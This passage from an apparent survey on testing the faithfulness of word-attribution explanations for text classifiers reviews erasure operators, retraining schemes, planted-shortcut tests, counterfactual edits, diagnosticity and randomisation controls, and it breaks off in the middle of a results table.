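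Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a test meant to avoid the problem by showing the highlights to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They counted which words occur most often with each label, then highlighted such words in each text as the explanation for the prediction. For a review that the classifier labeled positive because of a rating of "7 / 10", this method would highlight "superb" whether or not the classifier had used it. With ten words per review, the separate model predicted the right label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full texts to pass the test. Training on random masks makes fragments normal inputs, but a test of whether the highlights predict the label can still reward words that the classifier ignored.

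### How the replacement operator changes the result

The strangeness of a fragment depends partly on what we put in place of the missing words. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for SNLI and SST-2, with ten training runs of each:

- The mask token operator puts the model's own mask token in each gap.
- The attention mask operator leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the network from drawing on it.
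- Deletion closes the gap, which makes the text shorter.
- The zero vector operator sets the token's embedding to zeros.
- Marginalising lets a language model propose words for the gap and averages the classifier's answers over the proposals.

They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, the same ones for each operator, and used the loss of accuracy as a sign of how strange the texts had become. The mask token and the attention mask did best. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and with RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. Accuracy is only a rough measure of strangeness, because if a language model fills "a ___ film" with "terrible", the text is normal but the classifier's answer is still wrong.

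For classifiers trained on masked copies, how words were removed hardly mattered. Hase and colleagues report only one clear difference, 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were removed.

The operator can also determine which explanation method scores best. The most direct evidence comes from *Back to the Baseline* by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), who tested only image classifiers. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a deletion test, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, and repeated the test with different operators, such as black pixels, average colours and random noise. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the operator, both for an older type of image network and for a transformer, the same type of network as BERT.

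They also proved that this can happen even with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take the function 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 3. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 1 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output on average by 1 for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. Gradient×Input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rank x₂ first, while the plain gradient ranks x₁ first. Both rankings are correct, since each measures the effect of a different change to the features.

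The same reasoning applies to text, although Picard and colleagues did not test it there. A method has an advantage when the test's operator handles missing words the same way the method does. Integrated gradients that start from zeros have an advantage under the zero vector operator, and LIME in its usual form has one under deletion because it deletes words to compute its scores.

Stable rankings are not necessarily better. In the insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked pixels, the order of the methods changed much less across operators. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Sufficiency resembles insertion because it keeps only a few words, so it should probably be trusted less than comprehensiveness with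 a small cut-off.

Picard and colleagues want an operator to remove information while keeping the input normal, and they found that existing operators achieve one at the expense of the other. Realistic replacements don't solve this because they can put the same information back. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an image generator filling in the background adds more snow, so the evidence remains. Similarly, a language model that replaces "superb" with "great" would leave the evidence in a film review. Picard and colleagues propose using an image optimised to produce no activity just before the network's last layer. This gave a better trade-off, but the image has to be made separately for each classifier.

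### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic correction in 2019, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It works as follows for text:

1. Compute an attribution for every text in the training, validation and test data.
2. Mask the top-ranked 10% of tokens in all of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its accuracy on the masked test data.
4. Repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and do the same with a random ranking.

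The new classifier learned from masked texts, so masked texts are normal inputs for it. If its accuracy is lower than under random masking, the explanation method found words that carry information about the label.

A retrained classifier can stay accurate without the masked words even if the original classifier relied on them. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If we mask "great", the retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead. Their recursive version of ROAR (remove and retrain) therefore computes new attributions with the retrained classifier after every round and keeps the earlier masks in place. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" first, and the next round masks it too. In an artificial problem with 16 features, four of them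 informative and interchangeable, the recursive version matched the correct result and plain ROAR did not.

Each method's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the random curve, divided by the largest area possible. A score of 100% means the first round of masking removed all the useful information, and 0 means the method did no better than chance. The tests covered attention and three gradient methods on eight datasets. The best method depended on both the classifier and the task. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 35% on IMDB and the gradient norm scored 25%, but on bAbI-3, a set of artificial reading puzzles, integrated gradients scored −28% and the gradient norm scored 34%.

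The procedure takes a lot of computation because it trains 45 new classifiers per method and dataset, five for each of nine cut-offs. It also needs attributions for the whole training set in every round, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP. On IMDB with RoBERTa, the gradient norm took 10 minutes to compute and integrated gradients took more than two hours.

A more basic objection, raised by Hsia and colleagues, is that the retrained model is no longer the one we wanted to explain. Madsen and colleagues accept that the result describes a type of classifier on a task and supports no certain conclusion about any single trained classifier. This is a serious drawback for someone who needs to know why a particular spam filter blocked an email.

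Masking words before retraining can also leak the label. Suppose that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and that a method ranks it highly for positive reviews but not for negative ones. Masking removes "and" from the positive reviews only. Any review that still contains it must be negative, so the retrained classifier can become more accurate than before. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

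Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this kind of leak explains why many respected methods did no better than chance under ROAR. They trace the leak to negative scores. In a business story about the sale of a football club, for example, the word "striker" gets a negative score because it counts towards sport and against business. Removing the highest-ranked words first deletes "striker" from sports stories but leaves it in business stories, so it becomes a reliable sign of business in the masked data.

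A word can get a negative score even when it supports the right answer. Suppose the right answer is business, and the logits are 1 for business and 0 for sport, so the probability of business is 0.73. A word that adds 0.5 to the business logit and 2 to the sport logit lowers that probability to 0.38. This happens only when the attribution explains the probability, so explaining the logit avoids it.

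Madsen and colleagues' results fit this account. Only three of their scores are clearly negative, and all three belong to signed methods, Gradient×Input or integrated gradients. The unsigned methods, gradient norm and attention, never scored below zero. A retraining test that compares signed and unsigned methods will therefore probably favour the unsigned ones.

Cai and colleagues suggest ranking features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and then measuring how accurate the classifier remains when only the top-ranked features are kept. To save time, they also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning of only the last layer, which leaves most of the original classifier unchanged. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster.

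Their experiments use only images, and their evidence for the new tests is weaker than it looks. They count it as a success that integrated gradients came first on all three of their small datasets, because in theory it should. But a test of explanation methods can't assume from theory which method is best. Their operator also replaces features with the same reference input that integrated gradients starts from, which gives that method the kind of advantage Picard and colleagues describe.

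### Fine-tuning a copy on random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid retraining for each method. Their procedure needs one extra model for the whole comparison:

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on texts with random tokens missing, up to a fixed share β of each text.
2. For each explanation, take the top-ranked words and remove a random part of them, never more than the share β of the whole text.
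3. Record whether the copy still gives the right answer, and average over many random draws.
4. Do the same with the words outside the top-ranked group.

The limit in step 2 keeps the test inputs within the range the copy has learned to handle. If β is 10% and a text has 100 words, the test removes at most ten words at a time, even if the explanation highlights fifty.

To check each test, Zheng and colleagues took one explanation, replaced more and more of it with noise, and measured whether the test ranked the cleaner versions higher. On one set of images, plain erasure and ROAR ranked the versions almost in reverse, while F-Fidelity's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the correct order. On the text datasets SST2 and BoolQ, plain erasure ranked the versions almost perfectly, and F-Fidelity did no better. They conclude that text classifiers often handle missing words well and recommend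 the simpler tests for them.

This supports ordinary erasure tests, but only in an easy case. An explanation that is one-fifth noise is plainly worse than the original, whereas LIME and integrated gradients may differ only slightly and make different kinds of errors. Hase and colleagues found that masked training greatly changed BERT's scores on some of the same data, so we should not assume that erasure tests are reliable for text classifiers.

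F-Fidelity has two further drawbacks. It tests explanations on a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, which may use words differently from the original. It also removes only some of the highlighted words, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss duplicate evidence and give a correct explanation a score of zero.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove parts of words instead of whole words. Their test sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero:

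1. Give each token a score a between 0 and 1 from the attribution.
2. For soft comprehensiveness, set each number in the token's embedding to zero with probability a. For soft sufficiency, keep each number with probability a.
3. Run the classifier on the damaged embeddings and record the fall in probability.
4. Compare this with the fall for an input made up entirely of zeros.

In the comprehensiveness test, a word with a score of 0.9 thus loses about 90% of its embedding, and one with a score of 0.2 loses about 20%. The test uses the whole attribution and needs no cut-off. It also takes little compute, since it requires no retraining and no series of removal steps.

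Zhao and Aletras judged the tests by how often they scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text, using five attribution methods and four datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better, but chance would give about 50%. Ties may explain part of the low figures, because the formulas count every rise in probability as zero and a tie doesn't count as a win for the real attribution. Even so, a test that scores real attributions above random ones only 53% of the time provides weak evidence for ranking attributions.

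Choosing soft or ordinary erasure can change the ranking of methods on text too. DeepLIFT beat random attributions more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness, but was second from last under ordinary comprehensiveness.

Soft erasure has two problems. First, no real text has half-empty embeddings, so the inputs may still be out-of-distribution, and zeros were among the worse operators in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. Second, the scores depend on the size of the attribution values as well as their order. If an attribution gave every word a score of 1, the comprehensiveness test would erase everything and the sufficiency test would keep everything, so the explanation would get a perfect result on both without distinguishing between words. In one news story, integrated gradients gave all the words similar scores and received 0.997 and 0.962 out of 1 on the tests. Anyone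 who uses soft erasure should at least rescale all attributions to the same total for each text.

### Choosing a replacement operator

None of these corrections is good enough to replace ordinary erasure on a fixed classifier, but they suggest how to choose the operator. The choice should come before anyone computes a score for an explanation:

1. If you train the classifier yourself, add randomly masked copies of the training texts, and never use the highlights of a method in the comparison to make them.
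2. Remove random words, for example 20%, 50% and 80% of each text, and measure the loss of accuracy with each candidate operator. Prefer the operators with the smallest loss. For BERT and similar models, start with the mask token and the attention mask. If a commercial service accepts only plain text, deletion may be the only option.
3. Replace every word and look at the output. If the classifier is still confident of one category, the operator itself acts as evidence, and you should choose another.
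4. Check whether the operator matches the reference input or the removal rule of any method in the comparison. If it does, add an operator that doesn't.
5. Run the whole comparison, including the random ranking, with at least two operators. If two methods change places, report that the test could not separate them.

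## Testing against evidence planted in the data

In an erasure test, the experimenter removes words from a text and infers from the change in the classifier's output which words it used. In another kind of test, the experimenter trains the classifier to rely on particular words. The right answer is then known in advance, and a faithful attribution has to rank those words first. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because it shows what the classifier relies on, which human highlights cannot do.

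### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but should not be expected to hold elsewhere, such as judging a film review only by its "7 / 10". Bastings and colleagues plant one on purpose:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the explanation methods should be able to find.
2. Copy a real dataset and add synthetic examples to it. These are texts from the same dataset with special tokens inserted and with the label that the shortcut prescribes. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
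3. Train one classifier on the original data and another of the same architecture on the mixed data.
4. Check that the second classifier uses the shortcut and that nothing else in the synthetic test set gives away the label.
5. Compute attributions for the synthetic test set with every method in the comparison.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

They tried three types of shortcut, using tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that never occur in the original data:

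- Single token: a text that contains "#0" has label 0, and a text that contains "#1" has label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a further special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Real shortcuts also depend on context and word order. The number 3 alone doesn't make a review negative, but "3 out of 10" does, and only when the words are in that order.

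To plant an ordered pair, the experimenter picks a random text and inserts the two tokens in random order at random positions. "A warm, funny film with a superb cast" might become "a #0 warm, funny film with #1 a superb cast" and get the label "negative". Bastings and colleagues made each dataset 20% larger this way. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so the classifier can't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

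### What the checks rule out

The classifier trained on the mixed data should score close to 100% on the synthetic test set. A score that high rules out that it ignored the shortcut, because the labels in that set were chosen at random and a classifier that relied on words like "superb" would be right only half the time. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM.

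The classifier trained on the original data should score 50% on the same test set, and it did. This rules out other clues to the label. If the experimenter had put "#0" only into reviews that were already negative, a classifier could have reached 100% by using words such as "dull" and "tedious", and the test would have wrongly penalised an attribution that highlighted them.

Both classifiers should also perform about equally well on the original test set. Otherwise, the planted data may have produced a classifier unlike the ones people use. The average drop in performance was at most 0.6 points.

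If a review is full of praise and its planted token also means "positive", the classifier may be using both, and these checks would not reveal it. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. This is one for a single token and two for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

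Suppose an attribution for a 20-token text ranks "#0" first and "#1" ninth. Precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9. If "#1" came third instead, precision would still be 0.5 but the rank would be 3, and a developer reading down the list would find both tokens much sooner. In one experiment, two ways of configuring the gradient had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21.

If a text has 20 tokens and two of them are planted, a random ranking has an expected precision of 0.10 in its top two places, and the lower-ranked planted token has an expected rank of 14. With 200 tokens, these values are 0.01 and 134. Mean ranks from datasets with different text lengths are therefore not comparable.

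A planted token that pushes the classifier towards its answer should rank at the top of the list, but some methods give it a strongly negative score, depending on which class they explain. Bastings and colleagues reversed the rankings of such methods before scoring them. Without this step, a method that found the token every time could look like the worst in the comparison.

### Whether success carries over to real evidence

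The main objection to this test is that a method may find planted tokens and still fail to explain how a classifier handles ordinary text. A planted token decides the label alone or with one other token, whereas the evidence in a real review may be spread over many words that strengthen, weaken or reverse each other.

The experiments give this objection some support. With the LSTM, one method found the single token every time on IMDB, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context. If success doesn't carry over to a slightly harder shortcut, it may not carry over to irony or double negation either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) raises a similar concern about tests of written reasoning, that a known answer is tied to the task constructed to obtain it.

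Bastings and colleagues reply that real classifiers do learn such rules. Some treat a negation as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, or the name of a social group as a sign of toxicity. Bastings and colleagues also point out that an attribution can only highlight words. If a classifier had learned a grammatical rule, hardly anyone could recognise it from a dozen highlighted words, so attributions are best suited to revealing shortcuts based on particular words.

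This reply is more convincing about failures than about successes. A method that misses a token that determines the answer by itself is unlikely to help with subtler evidence. There may be exceptions, because very strong evidence can push the probability so close to 1 that its gradient almost vanishes. A success shows only that the method can find the type of shortcut that was planted, in the type of network that was tested. It makes sense to plant the kind of shortcut one is worried about and at least one harder kind, and also to run an erasure test on an ordinary classifier.

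Erasure scores can't replace a known answer. Sun reports that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not always good indicators of whether a language model had used the documents in its prompt.

### TextFocus

A test with a partly known answer is possible without training a new classifier. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, join sentences of different classes into one text, which they call a mosaic. Half of the sentences belong to the class that the attribution has to explain. The test makes two assumptions:

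- Evidence for that class is in the sentences that belong to it.
- Evidence against that class is in the other sentences.

Mariotti and colleagues use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when it sees them alone. They divide each sentence's attribution scores by its length, and the TextFocus score is then the share of the total attribution that falls on the sentences where it should.

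For example, suppose the mosaic consists of "a truly warm film" and "a dull endless mess", and the class to explain is "positive". An attribution gives the first sentence +0.7 in positive scores and −0.1 in negative ones, and the second +0.1 and −1.1. Both sentences have four words, so the lengths cancel out. The correctly placed amounts are 0.7 and 1.1, out of a total of 2.0, so the score is 0.90. (The printed formula leaves the negative scores negative, which would let them cancel the positive ones, but it only makes sense with their absolute sizes.)

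An attribution unrelated to the labels should score about 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues confirmed this with a network that had random weights. Integrated gradients averaged 0.51 on that network and 0.91 on the trained classifier. The researchers also repeated one sentence several times within a mosaic and found that its position hardly affected how its words ranked by attribution.

The assumptions can fail, because a positive review may contain criticism and a mislabelled one may contain no evidence for its class. The test also scores only which sentence an attribution highlights, so highlighting "film" instead of "warm" in the same sentence gets full credit. The classifiers learned from single reviews, so a mosaic is an unusual input for them.

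The need for signed scores is a more serious problem when comparing methods. The gradient norm has no sign, so it would probably score about 0.5 however well it found the important words. Mariotti and colleagues instead averaged the numbers in each gradient vector, which keeps a sign, but this version scored no better than chance. Readers might conclude that simple gradients don't work, although the gradient norm found almost every planted token in BERT.

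A more recent test makes a single known change to a natural sentence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes the only sentiment word from an SST-2 sentence, or adds a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral one. It checks that the model's output moves in the expected direction before it evaluates the attributions. Without that check, a poor result could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that the test can't detect a right one. The paper scores features inside a language model rather than words, but checking the output first would also suit tests of word scores.

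### Counterfactual edits

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, keep the text natural by rewriting the important words instead of removing them. A counterfactual here is an edited text that gets a different answer from the classifier. The procedure needs a second language model, the editor:

1. Train the editor to restore texts in which a random 5% to 50% of tokens are missing, given the correct label.
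2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the classifier's second most likely label.
4. If the classifier's answer changes, record the share of masked tokens. If not, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The method that changes the classifier's answer with the least masking is the most faithful by this measure. The test assumes that the answer is easiest to change by masking the words the classifier relied on.

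Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a version not trained on the task, mask tokens made 93% to 99% of SST-2 texts out-of-distribution, while the editors made only 1% to 11% out-of-distribution. The choice of how to edit the text also affected the ranking of explanation methods. Different editors gave similar rankings, but the rankings from deletion, mask tokens and the other usual operators differed from each other.

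For Gemma fine-tuned on SST-2, at most about 2% of texts were out-of-distribution with any operator, and the rankings agreed well. This suggests that ordinary erasure may be good enough for fine-tuned classifiers. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to strange text, so the counts may be low partly because the measure no longer detects such text. Hase and colleagues found that fragments did affect the scores of fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

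The editor keeps the text natural but adds new evidence. If an attribution highlights the unimportant word "with", the editor may replace it with "terrible" and change the answer anyway. The score therefore depends partly on where a persuasive new word would fit. The range of scores is also narrow, since a text whose label never changes counts as 50%. With the fine-tuned model on SST-2, a random ranking needed 44% to 46% and the best method 32% to 35%. On AG-News with the other version, no method consistently beat the random ranking.

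### Testing a test

When two tests disagree about which method is best, it helps to know how good the tests are. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example in which LIME came first out of four methods on one test and last on another, for the same sentence and classifier. They propose to measure a test's diagnosticity, which is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

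D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Estimating it requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be better. Chan and colleagues took the better explanation, u, from a real method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and drew the scores in the worse one, v, at random. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. If each pair has at least a 95% chance of being in the right order, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points.

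The table gives averages over SST, IMDB and AG-News for BERT and for a convolutional network (CNN), an older type of classifier. The last column shows how many times each test runs the classifier per text.

| Test | What it measures | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
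| Monotonicity | Whether probability rises as more important words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Whether scores match the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few runs. The figure in the last row is only 8.1% because removing one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs end in ties, which count as failures. It doesn't mean that random scores usually do better on the test.

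The diagnosticity of 77% may be low partly because some of the real attributions were little better than noise. If that were true of a third of them, even a perfect test would score only about 83%. But random scores are an easy baseline. A test could distinguish real attributions from them every time and still be unable to separate LIME from integrated gradients, which a comparison requires.

The result also depends on the setting. When Zhao and Aletras compared real attributions with random ones, ordinary comprehensiveness did far worse, and their figures varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. Researchers should therefore check that a test works on the task they are studying.

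### Pairs from edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language. Random text would be too easy to spot among such explanations, so they instead edit facts in a language model. In one copy of the model Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer and an unfaithful explanation of the second's.

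The experiments applied this idea to two language models and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table shows the lowest, average and highest diagnosticity across the eight combinations of model and task. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

| Test | What it does | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
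| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word and, if the answer changes, looks for that word in the explanation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | As above | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning; the answer should stay the same | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
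| Adding mistakes | Puts errors into the reasoning; the answer should change | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots; the answer should change | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short; the answer should change | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.50 in every case, and its difference from chance was statistically significant in five of the eight. The extreme CC-SHAP figures come from the analogy task, where the edits often failed. In that task, the models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time.

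These figures are from the first version of the paper. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava report that filler tokens performed best overall, so the ranking of the tests is not settled. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) runs the filler-token test by replacing the whole reasoning with a single set of three dots, because repeated filler had proved less reliable.

These tests examine written explanations, so their numbers don't apply to word scores, but the problem of ties does. The filler test's diagnosticity on fact-checking with one of the models was 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it used the change in the answer's score. For word scores, a test based on probabilities will usually be more informative than one that counts changed answers, although Zaman and Srivastava warn that probability-based tests can be sensitive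 to noise.

The use of two models also carries over, and planted shortcuts make it easier. One could train two classifiers on the same reviews with different planted tokens, then write test texts that contain both tokens and that both classifiers label the same way. A correct attribution for one classifier would be wrong for the other. Unlike random scores, this wrong attribution would be a real explanation of the other classifier.

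### Rankings on other properties

Even a reliable test of faithfulness doesn't show which method is best in other respects. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations on four properties:

- Faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.
- Agreement with highlights made by people.
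- Simulatability, here the improvement in a second model's predictions of the classifier's answers when it also sees the explanations.
- Complexity, the entropy of the scores, which is 0 if one word has all the importance and highest if all words have equal scores.

The comparison covered scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. Each kind of score had three versions, based on Shapley values, attention or integrated gradients. Combining these three versions with two classifiers (BERT and BART) and two datasets (SNLI and FEVER) gave 12 cases. To keep the comparison fair, every explanation in a test covered the same number of tokens.

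The rankings differed by property. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases, but phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in 7 and the best simulatability in 9. Phrase pairs also agreed better with human highlights, whereas single tokens often agreed less well than a random selection. Sun and colleagues think phrases include context that makes sense to readers but that the classifier doesn't need. That would explain why removing phrases has less effect per word.

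Results also depended on the version used. Explanations based on Shapley values did well on comprehensiveness, but those for pairs of tokens or phrases agreed less than the other versions did with the pairs that people had marked. Reporting only an average over several properties could hide such a trade-off.

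## Random rankings, word-removal methods and direct search

Raw erasure scores depend on the classifier, so they are easier to interpret when compared with two limits. The lower limit is the score of a random ranking of the words, and the upper limit is the highest score that any ranking of the same words could get. Methods that score words by removing them usually come closest to the upper limit, partly because the tests also remove words.

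### Comparing an explanation with random word sets

DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings to get one figure for chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, go further and compare each explanation with many random word sets of the same size. They start from a rescaled form of sufficiency:

retention = [s(top words) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

Here, s is the model's score for its answer. "Top words" means the test keeps the top-ranked 20% of tokens and removes or replaces the rest. Retention is 1 if the kept words give the same score as the full text, and 0 if they give the same score as an empty input.

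Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a score of 0.78. The attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72 and an empty input scores 0.50, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The randomisation test then works as follows:

1. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens as the explanation.
2. Compute the retention of each set.
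3. Compute the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random sets that did at least as well) / (50 + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the explanation were another random set. In the example, the explanation beats 46 of the 50 sets, so the win rate is 92% and p is 5/51, or 0.098. Basu and Chakraborty call this strong faithfulness, but the p-value is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A win rate is much more informative when averaged over hundreds of texts.

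For a given text and operator, the explanation and the random sets all have the same denominator in the formula, so the empty-input score normally doesn't affect their ranking. But if a model gives "positive" 0.80 on an empty prompt and 0.70 on a mixed review, the denominator is negative, and the word sets that preserve the answer worst rank highest. Comparing the raw scores of the kept words avoids this.

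### How much the operator matters

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts each from SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. They scored one attention method and one gradient method with two replacement operators, deletion and retrieval infill. Retrieval infill fills the gaps with tokens from other texts, after filtering out tokens that indicate a label.

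The largest difference was for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. The gradient method's win rate hardly changed, at 83.7% and 83.4%. A paper that used only deletion would have ranked attention slightly ahead, even though it was 41 points behind the gradient method with infill.

The effect was smaller in most cases. Switching operators moved attention's win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. On short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points. On IMDB, infill usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

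### Whether explanations did worse than chance

Basu and Chakraborty report that explanations did worse than random words, with win rates below 50%, in 18 of the 56 English settings that used deletion. Fourteen of these were for the gradient method and four were for attention.

The count of 18 win rates below 50% makes the problem look worse than it is. If every explanation were useless, about half of the 56 win rates would fall below 50% by chance. Nine of the 18 are between 45% and 50%. The paper's published 95% intervals extend up to 5.5 points on either side, and intervals that wide would make all nine indistinguishable from chance. Only two of the 18 fall below 40%, the paper's threshold for strong failure.

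One of those two is GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where the gradient's win rate was 29.5%. In a separate test with three wordings of the prompt, GPT-2's accuracy on this task was 31% to 34%, about chance for three classes. The gradient's win rate was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on the wording.

The word-removal method can also push a win rate below 50%. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's removed tokens with an unknown-word token instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on SST-2 fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs, since models like GPT-2 can't handle such tokens. Deletion could have a similar but milder effect.

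Some of the failures are real. In four SST-2 sentences that the researchers examined, Llama-3.1's gradient attributions ranked a word such as "a" first and gave little or no weight to adjectives like "gorgeous". The win rate was 0% for all four sentences with both operators.

Even so, these results don't count against gradient methods in general. In describing their experiments, Basu and Chakraborty call the method only "gradient" and don't specify whether they used the gradient norm, Gradient×Input or something else. The choice matters because, in the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm found planted tokens in BERT far more often than Gradient×Input did. Basu and Chakraborty also left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

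### Why a significance rate of zero may not mean zero

For BERT, the same paper reports the share of texts on which an explanation was significantly better than random words. On SST-2, the rate was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for integrated gradients, attention and the gradient. On IMDB, it was 57.4% for the gradient, 33.2% for attention and 0% for LIME and integrated gradients. On e-SNLI, BoolQ and MultiRC, the rate was 0% for all four methods.

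Many of these zeros may result from how significance is calculated. Testing 500 texts produces some low p-values by chance, so the researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at a level of 0.10. It counts the k texts with the smallest p-values as significant, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most (k / 500) × 0.10.

The BERT experiments used 100 random sets per text, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099. That value passes only if k is at least 50. If the correction covers the 500 texts for one method, either at least 50 texts pass or none do, so the reported rate is either zero or at least 10%. A method that beat all 100 random sets on 49 texts would be listed at 0%, even though chance would produce only about five such texts.

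With 4,999 random sets, the smallest p-value would be 0.0002 and a single text could pass, but this takes about 2.5 million runs of the classifier for 500 texts. Reporting the average win rate with a confidence interval, without deciding whether each text passes, takes fewer runs.

### Explaining an untrained classifier

An explanation can score better than randomly chosen words without reflecting how the classifier works. For example, a fixed list of sentiment words would do this for most classifiers of film reviews. Another control therefore keeps the explanation method the same and randomises the classifier.

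Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained 16 classifiers, one for each combination of four datasets and four models from the BERT family. They then kept the encoder, the large pretrained part of the model, but replaced the final layers, which turn the text's representation into an answer, with random ones. To score an explanation method, they replaced tokens in the method's order of importance and recorded the percentage they had to replace to change the answer, so lower is better. The table shows their results for BERT.

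| Method | SST2, trained | SST2, untrained | IMDB, trained | IMDB, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 50 | 42 | 46 | 35 |
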